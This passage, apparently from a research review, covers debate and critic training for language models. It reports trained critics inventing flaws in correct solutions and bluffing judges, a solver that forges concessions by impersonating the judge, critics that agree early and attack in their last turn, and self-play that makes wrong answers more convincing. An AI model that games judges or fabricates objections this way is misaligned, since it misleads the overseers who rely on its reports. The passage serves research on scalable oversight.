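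They also tried the logarithm of the judge's confidence and its log-odds as rewards. In a test with one round of training, debaters trained on the plain confidence won 58% to 59% of their debates against debaters trained on those alternatives, so they kept the plain version.

### Best-of-N as a weaker form of the same pressure

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N sampling in 2026 as a cheaper stand-in for debate training and worked out exactly how much pressure it applies. Start with a pool of K arguments on one question, ranked by the judge's score from 1 (worst) to K (best). Draw N arguments at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and keep the highest-scoring one. The probability of keeping the argument with rank k is

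(k/K)^N − ((k − 1)/K)^N.

The first term is the probability that every draw ranks at or below k. The second is the probability that every draw ranks below k, in which case argument k never comes up.

With N = 10 draws from a pool of 50 arguments, the best argument is selected with probability 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, compared with 2% for a single draw. The selected argument is one of the top five 65% of the time, while the argument ranked 25th is selected about once in 2,100 attempts. The same formula applies to a critic with the ranking reversed, because the critic's goal is to make the judge's score for the answer as low as possible.

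Best-of-N selection can only choose among arguments that the model already writes. If a critic concedes in 95% of its critiques of correct answers, ten draws include at least one objection only 40% of the time. Training doesn't have this limit, because each update starts from the last one. An initially rare type of objection can become common, and the model can then find variations on it that it would almost never have written before. Best-of-N also selects separately for each question, and Arcadia Alignment warns that the method therefore can't show whether training would teach tricks that work on the judge whatever the question.

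The selection pressure is still considerable. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, raising N changed the win rate of the player proposing an answer by more than 20 percentage points. In some cases the player's accuracy also fell, which suggests that selection was already favoring outputs that exploited the judge's errors. With 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques of each and 20 replies to each critique, one question takes about 52,500 model calls and costs around $500.

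### Learned effort and learned direction

Arnesen and colleagues trained a debater and Kenton and colleagues trained a critic, both with a reward for winning, but the two models learned different things. The debater's prompt assigns it one of two answers to defend, chosen at random, and the assigned answer is correct exactly half the time. Both speeches in every training pair follow the same prompt and support the same side, so the pairs teach the model to argue harder for its assigned side, not to prefer one side to the other. The prompt still determines which side the model takes, so if the developer swaps the two answers, the trained model should argue the opposite case with similar vigour.

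Bob's reward is always the share of votes against Alice's answer. When he writes several critiques of a correct solution, some may confirm it and others attack it, so the update compares critiques by which side they take as well as by how well they argue. The attacks score higher, so the model learns to attack. The "Honest Broker" prompt instructs Bob to confirm correct solutions, but the reward doesn't depend on whether he follows it, and Kenton and colleagues found that the reward overrode the instruction.

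A model's learned partisanship still depends on text in the prompt to trigger it. Alice and Bob share one set of weights, and the model is rewarded as Alice when the judge accepts the answer, so training teaches it to associate each role with a side. A prompt that casts it as Bob then produces objections, even if the rest of the prompt describes a fairer job. A developer can test for this by changing the instruction while keeping the role the same. If the model changes sides, its partisanship came from the instruction.

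A reward can make a model favour one side without specifically rewarding attacks. *Critique to Verify* (2025) trained a model to read a solution, write a critique and end with "True" or "False", and rewarded it for giving the correct verdict. When the training data contained unequal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the model quickly drifted towards answering "False" to everything. If, say, 80% of the solutions are wrong, always answering "False" gets more reward than a careful review that is right 75% of the time. Using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions solved the problem, much as randomly assigning sides keeps a debater neutral.

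*Critique-RL* (2025) reports a related failure. In its early experiments, the critic's reward depended on the solver's answers before and after reading the critique. The critics tended to become too conservative or too aggressive, and none of the three rewards tested did much to improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A reward that doesn't depend directly on that ability leaves room for a critic to develop a bias in one direction by accident.

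Best-of-N selection can strengthen either a critic's effort or its direction, depending on the prompt. Arcadia Alignment's prompts all told the critic not to concede, which already fixed its direction, so selection mostly changed how well it argued. Those experiments can't show whether a reward would have turned an honest critic into a partisan one.

When a critic has learned to argue in one direction, the judge learns less from the fact that it objected. Suppose that a trained critic objects to every wrong answer and to 19 out of 20 correct ones. Its objection hardly changes the odds that the answer is wrong, so the judge has to rely on the content of the objection. The same is true of a debater with an assigned side, but the judge usually knows that the side was assigned. The judge has no such warning about a trained critic whose prompt describes an honest reviewer.

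## What changes in debaters trained to win

Training and best-of-N selection both make debaters more persuasive, but these methods improve the judge's accuracy only if they help the debater with the true answer more than the one with the false answer. Three projects from 2023 and 2024 looked for this difference, with mixed results.

All three studies used questions from QuALITY, a reading test built on long texts, and hid the text from the judge, as Michael and colleagues had. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one, and software marked whether each quotation they used was genuine.

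### The advantage of defending the truth

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, varied debaters' strength mainly through best-of-N selection, without changing their weights. A copy of GPT-4-Turbo that had not read the story picked the most persuasive of up to 32 candidate arguments. They made 20 debaters this way, ran a tournament, and gave each debater one Elo rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between these ratings, and is 76% when the rating for correct answers is 200 points higher. Adding 100 points to both ratings makes the debater much more persuasive but leaves accuracy unchanged.

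In the tournament, debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and the gap was wider for stronger debaters. On a separate set of questions, judges were also more accurate when stronger debaters debated copies of themselves. Selection never used the correct answers, so the gain came only from choosing arguments a judge would like.

The same selection had the opposite effect on consultants. Judge accuracy fell as they became more persuasive, because selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that assistant training had already made the models good at arguing for the truth and poor at arguing for falsehoods, so they had more room to improve at arguing for falsehoods. The table shows judge accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo as the expert and best-of-16 selection.

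| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

Selection may also have made the debaters more partisan. Khan and colleagues found that debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and reduced these concessions by choosing the most plausible wrong answer and revising the prompts. Scores for the 16 candidate arguments also varied more when a debater defended the wrong answer, which suggests that selection discarded many weak arguments, probably including any concessions.

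### From selection to training

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes using reinforcement learning to train debaters based on Claude 2. Each debater wrote a single speech without seeing its opponent's, because earlier attempts had produced models that failed to engage with each other over several rounds. A debater's main reward was the judge's score for its own answer minus the score for the other answer.

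Training raised the debaters' Elo ratings, and best-of-N selection raised them further. But judges were not clearly more accurate when the debaters were stronger, which Radhakrishnan thought was probably because the models had limited ability. Training the judge on the correct answers raised its accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that received the same training but saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, so the trained judge had not simply learned to guess without the arguments.

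Arnesen and colleagues found the link a year later with a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B. The final model won 67% of its debates against the other versions saved during training, while the version trained only on transcripts of earlier debates won 31%. The final model won 82.5% of the direct matches between these two. On 433 test questions, judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the final model than with the starting one, a highly statistically significant difference in the researchers' test.

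The gain in accuracy is much smaller than the gain in persuasiveness. The rise from 31% to 67% is equivalent to about 260 Elo points. Judge accuracy averaged 77% across the versions, and a rise from, say, 75% to 79% requires the gap between C and W to grow by only about 40 points. The comparison is rough because the tournament totalled results over both sides of each question, which exaggerates differences in skill. Still, most of what the debater learned seems to have made it more persuasive whichever answer it defended.

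Arnesen and colleagues also trained debaters that gave only one speech, and judge accuracy still rose with the debaters' skill, so the single-speech format doesn't explain why Radhakrishnan found no such gain. Radhakrishnan's debaters quoted roughly the same amount of the text throughout training, whereas Arnesen's quoted far more as they improved. That may explain the different results, but the two projects also differed in their models, judges and training methods.

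### More quotation, not always better

The fully trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting model's. Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants to persuade the same judge with no opponent. By the end of training, the consultants quoted 70% fewer words, a barely significant trend, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated quotes from their first. Training the consultants raised the share of cases in which the judge accepted their answer from 36% to about 50%, with no clear gain in accuracy.

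Quotations help a judge who can't read the story, especially when the debater can't add much to them. In a test by Khan and colleagues, judges were most accurate when the experts could use only quotations, less accurate when the experts could also argue, and least accurate when the experts could only argue. Stronger debaters used more and longer genuine quotations, while weaker ones made up more quotations.

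Transcripts from Arnesen and colleagues illustrate the extra quotation. In one debate, the question is whether a man in a science-fiction story wants to ask his girlfriend to marry him forever or to live with him for a while. Before any debate training, the model opens with "Ladies and gentlemen", quotes nothing, and argues that a woman so fixated on punctuality can't be ready for marriage. After training on transcripts, it quotes the proposals the man has rehearsed, but then repeats the same few sentences until it runs out of space.

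The fully trained model quotes more of the story, though some of the quotations are padding. The debater arguing for lifelong marriage ends both speeches by quoting a long passage in which the man kicks the door of a broken lift, and offers it as proof of his devotion. The opponent claims that one of this debater's quotations doesn't appear in the story, and then quotes the same sentence. The judge can see from the software's marks that the accusation is false. One debate can't show how common such moves were, but it shows that a higher count of quoted words can include irrelevant ones.

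### Arguing harder without refuting better

The case for debate depends largely on debaters refuting each other. To see how much refutation mattered, Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy. In single consultancy, the judge reads one consultant's speeches. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the scores. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches side by side, but neither has seen the other's.

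The table gives judge accuracy averaged over the versions saved during training. A question counts as easy if the starting debater chose the correct answer when asked which one it would rather defend. It did so on 66% of questions.

| Format | All questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
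| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Hearing a case for each answer accounts for about 4 of the 9 points between single consultancy and debate, and reading the two cases together accounts for another 3. The remaining 2 points cover everything else, including refutation. Nearly all of them come from the hard questions, where debate beat double consultancy by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the easy ones.

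Even those 2 points may not come from refutation, because the consultants had also trained without opponents. The single-speech experiments help separate the two explanations. When each side speaks once, neither can answer the other, so debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge and differ only in how the models trained. At the start of training, judges were equally accurate with both. In the second half, they were more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, although the difference from the final consultant was not significant. Adding a second speech per side, the only one that could contain a direct reply, did not measurably change judges' accuracy.

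Training with an opponent can therefore improve a debater's arguments even if the debater never learns to answer its opponent. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks worse next to a speech full of evidence. Suppose that repeating a claim raises the judge's confidence by the same amount whichever answer it supports. A consultant has no opponent, so it always gains from repetition. When two debaters both repeat themselves, the effects cancel, and the one that quotes page 31 of the bridge report wins. This would explain why the consultants learned to rely on repetition and the debaters on quotation.

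Others have found that later speeches add little. When Khan and colleagues extended debates to as many as six rounds, accuracy didn't improve, and with a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, it fell after two rounds. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested untrained models on code and logic problems and found that most of the benefit came from the critic's opening stance, while rebuttals neither raised nor lowered accuracy.

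These results don't show that refutation is useless, because the debaters may have been bad at it. Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly, and in 26% it had not responded adequately to its opponent. Better replies might have prevented some of those errors. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on mathematics, letting the first player reply to its critic made up for a weaker judge, so a reply can matter when the judge struggles to assess the objection alone.

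### When nobody argues back

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied what a model learns from persuading a judge when it has no debate opponent. In this method, which the study calls self-play, a model answers school mathematics problems, judges its own answers without an answer key, and trains to prefer the ones it accepted to the ones it rejected. Unlike an assigned debater, the model chooses its own answer, so it is not partisan in the same way.

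With a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers became more convincing. On a smaller sample, the original model, used as a fixed judge, accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after it. Zhou attributes this to the reward, because training the same model to prefer correct answers produced no such inflation and slightly improved its accuracy.

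Zhou measures the problem by how far the acceptance rate exceeds the accuracy rate:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − accuracy × (share of right answers rejected).

The gap can't be larger than 1 − accuracy, because a judge can only be fooled by wrong answers. A model that gets 20% right can have a gap of up to 80 points, and this one reached 73.5. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning at length. When it could reason, it got about 84% right on a related set of problems, and the gap was only 8.6 points. On questions about common misconceptions, where accuracy was 89%, there was no inflation. The effect also depended on chance, appearing in three of five runs with another model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. The headline numbers therefore come from a model near the limit of its ability, which is also where people would most need a reliable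 judge.

When the judge had to write down its own answer before assessing the model's, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. This defence works well when the judge can solve the problem, as it did about 93% of the time here. It helps little when the judge can't work out the answer, which is the situation debate is meant for. Zhou therefore treats the result as evidence about consultancy, not debate, where an opponent might have pointed out the errors.

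### Do the gains carry over to other judges?

A debater could win by learning the quirks of the judge it trained against. The models had trained against a specially tuned version of GPT-4-Turbo, so Arnesen and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-4o judge speeches from different stages of training. The debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, meaning that versions that did better with one judge also did better with the other. For the consultants, the correlation was only 0.51. The researchers suggest that the debaters learned generally useful arguments, while the consultants learned tricks that worked on one judge.

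The comparison may overstate the difference. The consultants' win rates ranged from 36% to about 50%, while the debaters' ranged from 31% to 67%, and the same amount of noise lowers a correlation more when the range is narrower. Both judges also came from OpenAI and may share weaknesses.

Zhou's experiments show that bad arguments can also persuade judges that took no part in the training. The table gives the share of the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of three training runs.

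| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Training against all three judges at once did not fix this. The model learned to satisfy all three, and Qwen3 14B, a judge not used in training, accepted even more of its wrong answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar problem in general assistant training. Models trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to produce outputs that exploited those judges, and these outputs also scored well on a widely used benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

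A high correlation between judges could come from useful arguments or from shared blind spots. The better evidence for debate is that judges' accuracy rises with the debaters' win rate. Khan and colleagues found this with GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, although GPT-4-Turbo selected the arguments in every case. When a different model selected them, the link between debater strength and judge accuracy was weaker.

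A debater's rating from model judges may not predict how useful it is to people. Best-of-4 Claude 2.1 and best-of-16 GPT-3.5 seemed about equally useful to human judges, although model judges had rated them 139 points apart. Best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo was rated only 62 points above Claude 2.1 but led to clearly better human verdicts. Khan and colleagues conclude that different things persuade people and models.

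### One task and a hidden text

These debate results come from reading questions in which the debaters' only advantage is that they can see the text. An extra quotation shows the judge more of that text, and software can confirm that the quotation is genuine. But an expert in physics or programming often knows things that no single passage can prove. Khan and colleagues warn that, without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story to support it.

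Results are less consistent in newer work without hidden text. The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* were prompted copies of Claude Opus 4.5 arguing about little-known scientific and technological developments. In one version of the experiment, reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. These debaters weren't trained to win, so the results can't show whether training would have helped, but they show that a benefit for one judge may not extend to another.

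The trained debaters were also far weaker than current models. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger ones might find strategies that confuse the judge, such as long chains of reasoning with an error that the opponent can't point to concisely. Their experiment probably didn't test that possibility, since the debater was an 8-billion-parameter model that padded its speeches with a passage about a broken lift.

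## What trained critics do when prompt and reward disagree

A debater's prompt and reward agree, but a critic's can conflict, for example when the prompt tells the critic to be fair and the reward depends only on winning. The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues is the most direct test of this conflict so far, because they varied the critic's instructions but kept the model and reward the same.

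### An honest prompt and an adversarial one

The experiment started from a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and trained it on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which got about 67% of the problems right when it had to solve them itself. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so for most of the experiment a weaker model was grading a stronger one. The correct answers were used only to measure the results.

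The main debate result combines four runs. Three used the "Honest Broker" prompt for Bob, the critic, with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and the fourth used the "Incentive-Aligned" prompt. The Honest Broker prompt instructs Bob to confirm correct solutions and to put the truth above winning. It describes misleading the judge, or getting Alice unfairly penalised, as "a direct failure of your role". The Incentive-Aligned prompt does not instruct him to confirm anything.

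Early in training, Bob often conceded. By late training he rarely did, and both prompts had led to the same adversarial, nitpicking critic. He made two main kinds of critique. Some pointed out steps that Alice had really skipped or claims she hadn't justified, and the judge found these convincing. Others picked at the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. These wording complaints rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but occasionally won one or two.

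Averaging the votes rewards Bob for nitpicking, even when his objections don't change the verdict. If all eight votes accept a correct solution that Bob has confirmed, he earns nothing. If a complaint about wording changes one vote, he earns 0.125, although the solution still wins by seven votes to one. A rule that rewarded Bob only for winning the majority would give him nothing in either case.

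Two of the published transcripts show how similar a real objection and a manufactured one can sound. In one, Alice assumed that a sum could reach its lower bound, and Bob correctly objected that it could not, so her minimum value was impossible. The judge ruled against her. In the other, Alice correctly found the two values of x, 64 and 1/4, that make three logarithmic expressions consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. Bob said she was wrong because she had applied the condition for a geometric sequence inconsistently. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

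In both critiques, Bob announces a "single, outcome-changing error". Both prompts include this phrase, but only for cases where he thinks Alice is wrong. The trained critic used it regardless, so the prompt still influenced Bob's wording even where it no longer determined whether he objected.

Bob seems to have learned most of this early. Kenton and colleagues replayed games between versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training. Bob's results improved clearly over roughly the first quarter of training, and Alice's over about the first 40%. Neither improved consistently after that.

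The finding that the two prompts ended in the same behavior needs some caution. It comes from a partly automated reading of transcripts, with no published concession rate, and only one run used the Incentive-Aligned prompt, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. The finding that the critic mostly stopped confirming correct solutions, despite an explicit instruction to confirm them, is much safer, because the drop from frequent to rare concessions was large enough to see without counting.

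The runs without a critic may help explain why conceding hurts Bob so much. Alice, trained only to win the judge's approval, learned to insert remarks in the voice of the judge or of the absent Bob. In one transcript, her solution includes a note that Bob can't find flaws. She impersonated one of them about 90% of the time when she was 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. Because she learned to forge concessions, the judge probably counts them heavily in a solution's favour. But she also impersonated the judge, so the forged concessions may not have been what worked.

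### Prompts that ask for the wrong verdict

Kenton and colleagues also ran the reverse test, prompting the players to mislead. Alice had to solve the problem privately, plant a subtle mistake that changed the final answer, and convince the judge that the result was correct. Bob got the stress-test prompt, which instructs him to seek the wrong verdict. The table lists Bob's three prompts alongside the reward, which was the same in every run.

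| | When Alice is right | When Alice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Honest Broker prompt | Confirm the solution | Explain the decisive error |
| Incentive-Aligned prompt | Don't confirm; point the judge to the part that most needs checking | Explain the decisive error |
| Misleading prompt | Invent a flaw | Defend the solution |
| Reward | Highest for the objection that wins most votes | Highest for the objection that wins most votes |

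The Honest Broker prompt conflicts with the reward only when Alice is right, and the misleading prompt conflicts with it only when she is wrong. The Incentive-Aligned prompt hardly conflicts with the reward.

At first Alice followed her prompt to mislead, often clumsily. One problem asked for the smallest whole number for which the number itself and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root, all rounded down, are all different. Her working showed that her method had failed, but she answered 1,024 anyway. The judge noticed that the seventh and eighth roots of 1,024 both round down to 2. At other times she revealed that she was meant to mislead, as in "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

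With training, Alice's accuracy rose to about the same peak as in the runs with ordinary prompts, and her behavior became indistinguishable from her behavior in those runs. Kenton and colleagues think she learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge.

If the reward overrides the prompt, the result depends on the judge. A wrong answer that the judge accepts earns as much as a right one, so the reward discourages only deception that fails. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the misled Alice spent about 20% of training learning to ignore her prompt. She then began to exploit the judge's errors, as the ordinary Alice did, so overriding the instruction to deceive had not made her honest.

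The misled Bob was tested only with this weakened judge and a misled Alice. Early on he was vague and pedantic, and he often missed blatant errors or conceded to flawed mathematics. This was close to what his prompt demanded, since Alice was usually wrong at that stage. Later he invented arithmetic errors and other flaws, and training didn't correct this. The judge accepted many of these critiques, and its verdicts were worse than in the runs with ordinary prompts, although Alice's accuracy rose about as much as in those runs.

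The table shows why training didn't remove the fabrications. When Alice is right, the misleading prompt tells Bob to invent a flaw, and an invented flaw also earns him votes. Training should have removed his defences of wrong solutions, because they lower his reward, but Kenton and colleagues don't report how often he still offered them late in training. So the claim that the reward overrides prompted misalignment is well supported for the solver but only partly tested for the critic.

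It's also unclear how much of the fabrication came from the prompt, because a weak judge alone was enough to produce a critic that lied. With the weakened judge, Bob relied mainly on bluffing even when his prompt was ordinary. He made up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the question, and he used bold type and capitals for emphasis. His valid critiques mostly caught her copying mistakes. Judge accuracy was lower when Bob's prompt told him to mislead, so the instruction probably did some harm of its own.

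Some apparent bluffing may be the critic following its prompt, though. In one transcript with the weakened judge, Bob asks the judge to look carefully at Alice's correct calculation of a derivative, without saying what is wrong with it. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a vague bluff, but the Incentive-Aligned prompt tells a critic who can't find an error to do almost exactly this. Readers can't tell from the critique alone whether the critic learned to do this in training or was following the prompt.

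Kenton and colleagues call prompted misalignment "a relatively mild stress test" and leave misbehavior trained into a model's weights to future work. The test is mild mainly because Alice followed her prompt openly and on every problem, so her reward was low from the start and each update had something to correct. If earlier training had taught a model to mislead only in situations that never came up in the debates, the model would solve the mathematics problems correctly, earn full reward, and keep the tendency. The experiment shows that training on reward can override a few sentences of bad instruction, which is much easier than removing such a tendency.

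### An instruction that the reward enforced

Bob's prompt also told him not to exceed a word limit, and he obeyed it. The limit was necessary. In preliminary runs without one, his critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Kenton and colleagues add in a commentary on the experiment that Alice's accuracy collapsed in those runs. With a limit, the game stayed balanced. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and could occasionally dominate, but Alice's accuracy remained stable.

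Bob's prompt contained both a word limit and an instruction to confirm correct solutions. Going over the limit reduced his reward in proportion to the excess, but attacking a correct solution earned him some reward. Designers apparently have to build an instruction into the reward if they want it to survive training. That is easy for length, because a program can count words, but hard for honesty, because deciding whether Bob should have conceded requires knowing whether Alice was right, and debate is meant for cases where nobody knows.

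Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a word limit that stops the critic from padding may also stop it from making a subtle point clearly. The limit does little to change the critic's tone. Bob stayed within it but still wrote in capitals and insisted that the judge had to rule against Alice because of some catastrophic flaw.

Kenton and colleagues had hoped Bob would act more like a defence lawyer, who argues a client's case as well as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that Bob may lie, since only Alice's first solution matters to them. But they admit that he fell short of this model and that his behaviour "does not necessarily inspire confidence". They suspect the order of play is partly to blame, since Bob can tailor his critique to Alice's solution, while her solution has to stand up to any critique he might invent. Allowing draws would seem to give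 a critic an easier option than attacking, but in preliminary runs debate with draws did no better than training without a critic.

### Agreeing first, attacking last

Another 2026 experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, used a similar design and led to worse exploitation of the judge. It trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder questions in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, with Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the short version of the game, a proposer gave a solution and a critic replied. In the longer version, the proposer could then answer the critique, and the critic had the last word.

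The debaters' instructions included a note about seeking the truth, but the critic still learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeatedly calling it inadequate or incomplete. The Honest Broker prompt led to the same pattern in a different model with a different judge, so that earlier result is less likely to be peculiar to one company's system.

In the longer game, the critic found a second trick. It said in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it as wrong in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. This probably helped because it left the proposer with nothing to rebut in its one reply, though the experiment didn't isolate the reason.

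An early concession from a trained critic is therefore less informative than a concession from a prompted advocate. When prompted advocates conceded in conversations with people, they had almost always been defending a false answer, but a trained critic can agree early as a tactic. A judge who relaxed after the first turn would be making a mistake, and so would a researcher who measured concessions only in that turn, because the most hostile critic would appear to be the most honest.

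The judge rejected correct solutions more and more often as training went on. In the longer game, the quality of the Llama judge's verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps. With a stronger judge, an untrained copy of the debaters' own model, the quality also fell, but more slowly and by less.

Even so, the proposer's solutions kept getting more accurate. Training compares several attempts at the same question, so it can favour correct solutions even when the judge rejects most of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harsh critiques lead the judge to accept only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average, so training still favours it. The proposer would stop learning only if the critic made the judge accept correct and wrong solutions at the same rate. A dishonest critic can therefore still be useful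 for training, up to a point that neither experiment has found.

These results come from a single training run for each version of the game, so they are more an illustration than a measurement. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had nearly mastered its problems before training, and that a cap of 768 tokens restricted its reasoning. The length allowed for critiques may matter too. The critic could also write up to 768 tokens, several times Bob's maximum of 150 words, and having no length limit was what let Bob take over the game. One obvious fix is to penalize the critic when the proposer shows that an objection was spurious. Another is to make both players submit their final statements at the same time. With either fix, though, the critic might just look for objections that the proposer can't refute in the space available.

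### Other rewards, other critics

In all these runs, the critic earned more when the judge ruled against the solution. Changing this reward changes how the critic behaves. Kenton and colleagues changed it by basing it on the correct answers, and trained only the critic, Bob, on solutions from a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash model.

In one version, Bob acted as a judge and earned reward for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. He learned to do this reasonably well, including on problems outside the training set. This makes it less likely that the critic in the debates attacked correct solutions out of honest confusion, though it doesn't prove that the critic knew better, because that critic never had this training. It also shows that the same model would learn to confirm correct solutions under a different reward.

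In the other version, Bob earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, but he improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too noisy for him to learn from, or too resistant to persuasion. At least for this pair of models, leading a judge to the truth seems harder to learn than lowering its confidence. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to replace adversarial critics with helpful ones, since it implies that the adversarial reward is popular partly because models can learn from it.

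An older line of work rewarded critics for being useful to people. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, following instructions to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks. The critic was trained with standard RLHF, using a second model that predicted the contractors' overall ratings.

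CriticGPT had no side, no opponent and no verdict to win. The raters had usually inserted the bugs themselves, so they knew what was wrong with the code, and an invented fault was likely to lower CriticGPT's reward. An invented fault lowered Bob's reward only if it failed to sway the judge.

McAleese and colleagues found that their trained critic invented fewer bugs and raised fewer trivial complaints than ChatGPT prompted to write critiques. Its rate of these problems was still well above that of human reviewers, and they describe it as quite high in absolute terms. Even so, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring bugs.

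Before any further adjustment, training had made CriticGPT more cautious. It reported fewer problems, each more likely to be real, and could be less thorough than prompted ChatGPT on bugs that people had already found. Some of that gap exists because ChatGPT had received more training. CriticGPT was both more accurate and more thorough than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. The reward also made CriticGPT more concise than the model it was compared with, whereas Bob wrote more and more when there was no word limit.

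The underlying trade-off is that a critique with more claims is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues turned this into a setting. For each piece of code they generated 28 candidate critiques, each of which attached its comments to highlighted passages, and kept the one with the highest value of

rating predicted by the second model + m × (number of highlighted passages).

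Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critique with two comments has a predicted rating of 1.0 and one with five comments has a rating of 0.7. If each comment adds m = 0.05 to the rating, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the shorter critique scores higher. If m is 0.2, the totals are 1.4 and 1.7, so the longer one does. The developer can therefore adjust how readily the critic reports problems after training, without changing its weights. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best for training other models, because testing that would have required a separate round of data collection for each setting.

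The result depended on the raters knowing where the bugs were. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unmodified code, the raters agreed with one another less, and the critics were much worse. Most of the training code also contained a bug, so CriticGPT rarely had to recognize correct work and say it was correct, as Bob must under the Honest Broker prompt. Its restraint is therefore stronger evidence about whether it invents extra faults in flawed work than about how it would have treated flawless work.

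Where the correct answer is available, a designer can reward the critic for it directly. In *MADA-RL* (2026), several models answer a question, and the critic reads their responses and then gives its own answer. The main part of its training signal is

2 × (critic's correctness − average correctness of the other models),

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every other model is wrong and the critic is right, it gets 2. If they are all right and the critic is right too, it gets 0, and if it talks itself into a wrong answer there, it gets −2. Disagreement for its own sake is therefore expensive exactly where Bob found it profitable. Agreeing with a correct group earns no bonus, but it avoids the loss. The formula pays most for independence on the questions where the group fails, which is what designers usually want from a dissenter. It can't be used when nobody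 has the answers.

*RLAC* keeps the critic adversarial but rewards it only for faults that an external validator confirms, for instance by running a test on a program or looking up a fact. Like Bob and unlike CriticGPT, this critic always objects. It learns from pairs of objections, one that the validator confirmed and one that it rejected. When an answer has no faults, an accurate validator rejects every objection, so there is no pair and the critic learns nothing from that answer. Bob, by contrast, was trained on correct solutions too, and learned to make them look wrong.

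The two critics also developed in opposite ways. Bob conceded often at first and ended up nitpicking. In the RLAC experiments on short biographies, the critic at first proposed minor or nonexistent mistakes, but got better at finding real errors over several rounds. On programming tasks, more than 39% of the trained critic's proposed tests still exposed real errors as the programs improved, while the rate for a critic that didn't learn fell from 42.3% to 33.9%.

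This depends on the validator being right. With random verdicts in place of the validator's, 60.7% of the facts in the biographies were correct after training, compared with 81.7% with the real validator and 61.9% for the untrained model.

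## Persuading people by instruction and by training

The trained debaters and critics learned to persuade model judges. In research on political persuasion, the judges are people, and one large project compared prompting and training by how much each changed people's opinions. Its advocates, like consultants, face no opponent.

### Measuring a change of opinion

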